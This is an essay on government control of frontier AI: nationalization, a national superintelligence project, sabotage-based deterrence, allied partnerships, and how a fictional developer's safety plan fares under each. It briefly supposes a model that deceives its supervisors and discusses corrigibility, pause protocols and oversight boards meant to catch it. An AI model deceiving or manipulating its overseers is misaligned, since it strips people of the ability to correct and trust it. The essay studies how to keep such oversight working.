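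Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes every form of government ownership, from nationalization to small stakes. He argues that competing companies discover what works by trying many ideas, while officials would have to pick winners and would then protect them. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran it in the late 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured it so completely that the government should abolish it. A more recent example is the government's special stake in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

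Thierer also fears that officials would shape what AI models tell people. David Sacks similarly predicted in June that government-controlled AI would "curate reality" and conduct mass surveillance of Americans (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's refusal to drop its limit on surveillance is some evidence that a private owner can resist this, but other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Much of Thierer's case is about the speed of innovation, so it doesn't settle whether state control would be safer. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might welcome the reviews and delays he complains about. His point about capture is more relevant to safety, because officials responsible for a project's success would have the same conflict of interest the Atomic Energy Commission had. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation to state ownership, and those would at least keep the developer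 separate from the regulator.

### Provocation of rivals

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a national race to build superintelligence could provoke a limited war. Most calls for a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, China would know it too. Superintelligence that could disable nuclear forces would threaten the survival of any country without it, and that country might risk cyberattacks or strikes on data centers and chip factories to stop the project.

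They see only three ways for the United States to race without a large risk of war, and all three have problems:

- China doesn't realize what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The project stays secret. This is unlikely, because satellites can see huge data centers and foreign intelligence services can watch power use and researchers' movements.
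- China believes it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is so close that neither side has time for safety work.

The third problem is especially awkward for supporters of a merger, because a lead long enough to allow a pause is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack. Good security has a similar drawback. The project can't gain much of a lead if China can steal the weights, but preventing theft makes force more attractive to China.

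In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that threats of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring any country from trying to dominate the others with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country tried, its rivals would secretly disrupt its training runs or, at worst, bomb its data centers. They believe this already describes relations between the AI powers, and they propose making it more stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centers far from cities, and letting each side see what happens inside the other's.

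On this view, the threat depends on what a project could do, so a private company about to build superintelligence would also be a target. State control would still matter in practice, because a merged project with a few large sites would be easier to disable and its purpose would be harder to present as commercial.

Nobody knows how likely an attack is. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not do it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. But Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader. China publicly responded to Mythos in 2026 mostly with export controls, which is mild evidence for restraint, but Mythos was far from superintelligence.

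One argument is that two rival countries could avoid a race to build superintelligence, because each would prefer that neither of them built it. In one example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and p + 1 from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever p is above about 11%, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give it enough confidence to do so.

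That conclusion depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. If it were worth 9, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, each country would race whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to supporters of racing and argues that they overestimate the value of winning and overlook how much one country's race encourages the other's. Katzke and Futerman give winning alone a low value because the winner might lose control of its AI or its own democracy. A president who expected to keep control of both would value winning much more.

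A merger could also make a treaty between the United States and China harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research. But neither government can promise to stop a training run unless it has power over its own developers, so a treaty requires some state control, even though a state project to build superintelligence would make one less likely.

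### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership, run by the United States and its allies, that would carry out the largest training runs at well-guarded shared sites. It would begin with an agreed pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally make agreements with adversaries. Countries would join largely to get advanced chips, because a separate agreement would allow exports only to countries that regulated frontier AI properly.

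Belfield expects this to be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. The most convincing reason is that it would limit concentrated power, since an American president could not easily turn the project against domestic opponents if Britain or Japan shared control of it. The benefit would be much smaller if the United States kept all the weights and chips on its own soil.

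The partnership looks weaker on the other disputes. Involving more governments would give more people access to secrets and slow decisions in an emergency, although any partner with a veto could insist on a pause. China would stay outside until the last stage and might see the project as a military alliance. One possible answer, which Forethought has explored, is to model the project on the satellite organization Intelsat and treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon.

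Belfield thought in 2024 that frontier training would soon be too expensive for almost any company, which would make a joint project attractive. But the largest American technology companies' spending plans for 2026 suggest that they need partners less than he expected. He also expected the proposed institutions to take years or decades to build, which is far too long for a nearcast.

### The power to stop without a project to build

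A government can control AI training without training any models itself. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments prevent AGI by setting hard limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also be liable for harm even if they had been careful. Companies could still sell powerful tools that lacked AGI's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence.

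Forethought suggests a less drastic version, in which several companies continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would give the state the first of the five decision rights, or at least the part that lets it stop a training run. It could slow domestic racing about as well as a merger could, without giving one project exclusive access to the best models. It would also look less like a weapons program to China.

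Under this arrangement, officials could favor one company's applications, several sets of weights would still need guarding, and better algorithms would gradually let developers do more with the same computing power. China could also use the delay to catch up. But the arrangement keeps most of the safety benefits of state control and avoids the worst of the concentration of power, so I think it is a better choice than a merger unless companies prove unable to protect their weights. However, a government that wanted a weapon would be unlikely to choose it.

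## How a safety plan changes when the state is in charge

A developer's safety staff won't choose which form of state control they work under, so they need to know which parts of their plan would survive each one. Karnofsky's plan for Magma, his fictional developer, is a good test case because he wrote it for a company that makes its own decisions. The seven steps that matter here are securing the weights, testing the models, aligning them, deciding whether to pause, deploying the models Magma trusts, sharing its safety methods and allowing outside checks.

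*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a 2025 plan for a fictional developer also called Magma, devotes one sentence to a change of control: if Magma joined a joint project, "all the same considerations apply". That is mostly true of the engineering but much less so of the decisions. The plan ends with Magma handing its research to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff, joining a long coordinated pause, or slowing down alone and letting others overtake it. A company can choose to be overtaken, and the sacrifice makes its warnings more credible. The staff of a national project could not make that choice without the president's agreement.

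Suppose Magma has just trained a model that could do much of the developer's research, and tests suggest the model sometimes deceives its supervisors. The safety staff want three months to investigate.

### When the state controls releases

Magma would keep most of its plan if the state controlled only releases. It would still guard the weights and run its own tests. It would also still decide whether to take the three months, because officials who can only block a launch can't make it move faster.

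The state would control deployment, which affects safety as well as revenue. Karnofsky wants Magma to deploy models it trusts because they can patch security holes before a misaligned system exploits them, and because they would compete with such systems for money and influence. If officials held back a trustworthy model, the world would have weaker defenses against a careless developer's model. Magma therefore needs to be able to argue for a release as well as against one. A limited release to the people who maintain critical software, like Anthropic's release of Mythos, would keep much of the benefit.

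A rule about releases also doesn't restrict internal use. According to *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, AI that tripled the speed of software research would probably make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. At that rate, Magma would make 45 days' worth of ordinary progress during a 30-day government review, so officials might approve a model that Magma's staff had already improved on.

Magma would keep testing its models, but its managers might start to care mainly about the tests that determine whether a model can launch. The classified test under the June 2026 order measures only cyber ability. Safety staff would have to defend the budget for tests that no official requires, including tests for deception.

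State control could accidentally weaken outside safety checks. A ban on foreign users, like the one on Fable 5, would also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute. Magma could ask officials for a standing exemption for safety testing now, while nobody is in a hurry.

### When the state directs the work

Under a contract or order, Magma would still employ the engineers and probably hold the weights, but it would have a customer that is hard to refuse. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that companies consistently underestimate this difficulty, because the government is more than an ordinary buyer of AI for national security. Once military contractors build a model into their systems, the government has a direct interest in its reliable supply. It then sees a usage limit as a possible interruption, whatever the limit's purpose, which is roughly how the Pentagon saw Anthropic's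 two limits. The paper also claims that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every technology that shifts the balance of power. That claim is nearly true by definition, and Magma can't use it to predict how much of its other work the government would want to direct.

Magma can pause only if the contract or order allows it. If delivery is due in six weeks, Magma's managers can request an extension, but the official who handles the contract may lack both the authority to grant one and the knowledge to judge the evidence. Magma would do better to negotiate a clause beforehand that makes delivery conditional on passing agreed tests. Any dispute would then be about the test results rather than Magma's loyalty.

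The customer would take over some decisions about alignment. Karnofsky wants Magma's models to be honest, to help people understand their reasoning, and to be corrigible, meaning that they let people alter them or shut them down. Methods for making a model honest work the same way for any customer. Corrigibility requires deciding who has that power, and the choice matters because a corrigible model is only as safe as the people who control it. Karnofsky could leave the question open because Magma ran its own models. A military customer would want its own officers to be able to stop or change the model, and would probably want to ensure that Magma could not.

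Secrecy would limit what Magma could publish. If its staff learned how to detect deception by studying a classified model, officials might classify the finding too. Karnofsky wants Magma to share such methods so that less careful developers build safer systems, but those developers might never see a classified method. Outside reviewers would need clearances. Magma could keep more of its research publishable by doing as much safety work as possible on unclassified models and agreeing on a publication rule before the classified work begins.

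### When the state runs a single project

Under a single state project, Magma's engineers could still use most of their methods, but the state would make nearly all the decisions that had been the company's. With pooled chips, the engineers might be able to do more safety research than before.

Human feedback could become harder to collect. Magma relies on people to judge its models' work on a wide range of tasks, and Karnofsky suggests spending a lot of time getting each judgment right. If the model were classified, every judge would need a clearance, and cleared experts in biology or law may be scarce. The project could use AI systems as judges, but it would have to trust those systems.

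The biggest change is in how Magma uses alarming evidence. In Karnofsky's original plan, Magma shows the evidence to others and argues for slowing AI development everywhere. Staff in a classified project could not argue in public, so they would have to rely on internal reporting. But they would also have far fewer people to persuade, because a president who ran the only American project could stop all frontier training in the country with one order.

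| Step | State controls releases | State directs the work | State runs a single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights | Survives | Survives, but the customer may hold a copy | Passes to the state, probably with better protection |
| Test | Survives, alongside government tests | Survives, but officials may classify the results | Survives if the safety staff move with the models |
| Align | Survives | Methods survive; the customer influences what the model refuses | Methods survive; project leaders set the goals |
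| Decide whether to pause | Survives | Fails unless the terms allow it | Passes to the chain of command |
| Deploy | Passes to officials | Passes to the customer, for the work it directs | Passes to the state |
| Share safety methods | Mostly survives | Fails for classified work | Fails unless project leaders approve |
| Admit outside checks | Survives, though officials may exclude foreigners | Survives for cleared reviewers only | Fails unless a law provides for them |

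### Better security, fewer people

State control would help a safety plan most by improving security. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent 12 months studying how a national project could succeed or fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers.

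In November 2024 the Harrises toured a roughly $2 billion AI data center with former special forces operators. One operator thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security guessed that repairs would take six months to a year. Simple additions to the building would block the cheapest version of the attack, but none of the published security assessments that the Harrises knew of had identified it. People who have carried out such attacks for a government notice weaknesses that a company's guards miss.

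A physical attack could also make it easier for spies to steal the weights. If an attacker wrecked the best-protected site, the project might move its work to a less secure one.

Other weaknesses would take years to fix, whoever was in charge. Chinese factories make many of the electrical components in American data centers, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small chips that monitor servers and keep running even when the servers are off. A takeover in the last year before superintelligence would come too late to replace these parts. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* similarly recommends that companies start early on measures with long lead times, such as security features built into chips, and favor those that other developers can copy.

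Improving security would mean losing some of the project's staff. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at frontier developers were born abroad. Suppose Magma has 40 safety researchers, 22 of them foreign-born, and half of those can't get a clearance. It would lose 11 people, more than a quarter of the team, just as new managers arrived who didn't know why the existing safeguards were there. The Harrises want a faster clearance process and a larger version of the program that lets national laboratories hire foreigners.

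They also expect a project to monitor its employees closely and move them far from cities. They think many of the best researchers see their work as a calling and so would accept these conditions. People who are eager to build superintelligence seem most likely to accept them. Safety researchers who doubt that anyone should build it might be the first to leave.

The case for some secrecy is strong. Researchers told the Harrises that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. But a method for catching a deceptive model usually reveals less, and other developers need it more. A project that classified both by default would lose the benefit of sharing safety methods, and keeping those methods secret would add little security.

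Readers can check only part of this evidence, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and the public version is heavily redacted. The Harrises offer to explain some of the redactions in private briefings. They also relied heavily on people whose job is to look for threats, and such people may overestimate those threats.

### Who could stop a training run

At Magma, an engineer who finds signs of deception may be two or three conversations away from a chief executive who can halt the run. In a state project, the warning might have to pass through a team leader, a project director and a cabinet secretary before it reached the president, and each would have some reason to soften it. Company control is a low standard to match, though, since many of the insiders the Harrises interviewed doubted that their leaders would act on signs of deception under pressure to launch.

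The Harrises would shorten the chain by having the oversight team talk to researchers directly and constantly. Separate leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would all have to approve major decisions. A full-time expert on loss of control would report straight to the project's leadership and have some authority over development. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

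Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse designed a fuller set of rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, though she doesn't give their number, and she takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable. Her summary lists three priorities (the abstract promises four): keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. Seven features would put them into practice:

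- Information escalation. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. These triggers are well below the ones for a pause. Urgent warnings go through a channel like the one that carries critical intelligence to the president. Staff who object to a decision can take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and someone else can represent them so that they stay anonymous.
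- Pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once through a designated colleague, who avoids contact with the model in case it is manipulative. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt. Before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal use and before a model gains new access, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.
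- Board oversight. Congress creates a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority to accept or reject these safety cases. Decisions that are hard to reverse need a supermajority. The board judges technical safety and stays out of strategy toward other countries as far as possible.
- Audit and risk monitoring. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, check that staff follow the rules and look for ways the safety methods could fail. A separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, without deciding what to do about it.
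- Geopolitics division. Analysts who are independent of the developers track China's progress, so that nobody can exaggerate it to justify moving faster. They also write detailed plans for an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, stolen weights and an attempted coup inside the project.
- Verification project. A national laboratory outside the main project develops ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into chips. The work is less sensitive than the models, so foreign scientists could take part.
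- Automated research plan. The board approves limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they may speed up development. If they made it 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review. The project also prepares a list of safety questions for these systems to work on.

The emergency pause would let even a junior engineer stop a training run, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse it. Even so, false alarms would probably take up little training time. If 500 people could stop a run and each raised one false alarm every ten years, the project would have 50 false alarms a year. If each alarm stopped training for an hour, the project would lose about 0.6% of its training time, plus the time needed to restart.

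The board is harder to secure. Hastings-Woodhouse models it partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where President Trump dismissed a commissioner in June 2025. If a president can dismiss board members who vote against a training run, their decisions are binding only while he accepts them. Congress could write protections against dismissal into the law, but the courts might not uphold them.

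Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would also stop the project often, if its leaders followed them. She doesn't think anyone can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The Geopolitics Division is meant to ease the pressure to beat China by accurately estimating China's progress, which might show that there is time to wait. She points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution on false beliefs about how close Germany and the Soviet Union were to a bomb.

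The two proposals conflict most over China. The Harrises want a national project to delay China's AI work with offensive operations from the start, and they report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation seriously. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project, if it pauses over a catastrophic risk, to tell China, show it evidence and seek a treaty. A government that had spent two years sabotaging Chinese data centers would find it hard to convince Beijing that its pause was real. To keep the option of pausing, the government therefore has to limit its sabotage long before it needs to pause.

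The Harrises also give Magma's managers a larger role than the term "national project" implies. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. The Harrises suggest that the Department of Energy supervise a partnership with the developers and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The government would pay for those functions because investors have little reason to.

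Neither proposal includes a test of whether it would work. Hastings-Woodhouse argues mainly from other fields, including aviation, nuclear power and Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. In its first year, the intelligence channel she wants to copy cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is good evidence that a warning can travel quickly, but not that a president would act on one about a deceptive model. War games in which officials have to respond to such a warning would be an inexpensive way to find out more.

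### What to prepare before an order arrives

Magma can do some of this work now, and much of it would be useful even if no takeover came.

The easiest preparation is to write a response to each likely demand. The main demands are to delay a release, drop a usage limit, retrain a model, hand over the weights, give up computing power and keep working on a model that Magma wants to pause. Each response would name the person who decides and state what Magma would accept, what it would challenge in court and what it would ask for in return. If officials demanded a copy of the weights, for instance, Magma could ask for a record of everyone with access and for fresh tests before each new use.

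Safety cases need to remain usable after a change of owner. A safety case applies to a particular setting, and state control may change the users, the tools and the monitoring all at once. For example, Magma might argue that its staff would notice if the model began to misbehave. That argument fails if the model runs on a military network that Magma can't see, as Anthropic's did with Claude Gov. Magma's staff should therefore mark every claim that depends on the company and state what a new operator would have to do to keep it true. An official who had never met them could then see which safeguards were no longer in place.

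Magma should also get clearances for some of its safety researchers now, since it can't count on a fast process in a crisis. It could choose people who cover each main area of the work, and have the researchers without clearances write down what they know. An uncleared team should keep studying public models, because it could still publish and talk to outside experts after the classified work began.

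No company can create a board with statutory authority, but planners can draft the law that would. A useful draft would specify how the president nominates members, when he may remove them, what they can inspect and which decisions need their consent. It should also define the expertise members need, because a board of eminent computer scientists might be poorly qualified. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The Harrises expect the government to recognize the need for a project abruptly, and a bill that already existed would have a much better chance of passing than one written that week.

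A planner with limited time should start with the written responses and the safety cases, because they help under every form of state control. The board matters mainly if the government runs a project itself.

### Whether planning invites a takeover

Planning for a takeover could make one more likely. A published design for a national project shows officials that it is manageable and gives them an organizational chart. It is also easier for them to give orders to a company that is visibly ready to comply.

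However, officials who want to take over a developer no longer need a safety researcher to suggest it, because Schneier and Sanders, among others, have already argued for it in public. The Cairo Review notes that the question had mostly come up in AI safety circles, classified discussions and scenarios until the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought it into public view.

The information planners publish also affects how attractive a takeover looks to a government. A design with frequent pauses and a board whose decisions are binding makes a project less attractive to a government that mainly wants speed. A list of the orders that Magma would obey without resistance would make it more attractive. Planners can sensibly publish the safeguards and keep their negotiating positions private.

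### Whether outsiders would have any influence

A more serious concern is that officials in a crisis might ignore all of this. They would have their own advisers and lawyers, and they could classify the whole discussion.

Officials in a hurry tend to use what already exists. American governments that took over companies usually kept the people who knew how to run them, and DuPont's cautious engineering survived inside the Manhattan Project. A government that absorbed Magma would probably also keep using its tests for a while, because it would have no others. Developers are already trying to shape the state's role. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks, instead of companies acting alone, and asks for independent oversight. OpenAI has an interest in rules that suit it, but that request would be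 worth citing to both the company and the government if they later agreed to do without such oversight.

The Manhattan Project also shows the limits of such influence. In 1945, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Many scientists on the project objected in writing to using the bomb against Japan, without success. Safety researchers would probably have more influence over how a state project tests its models than over whether the country races to build them.
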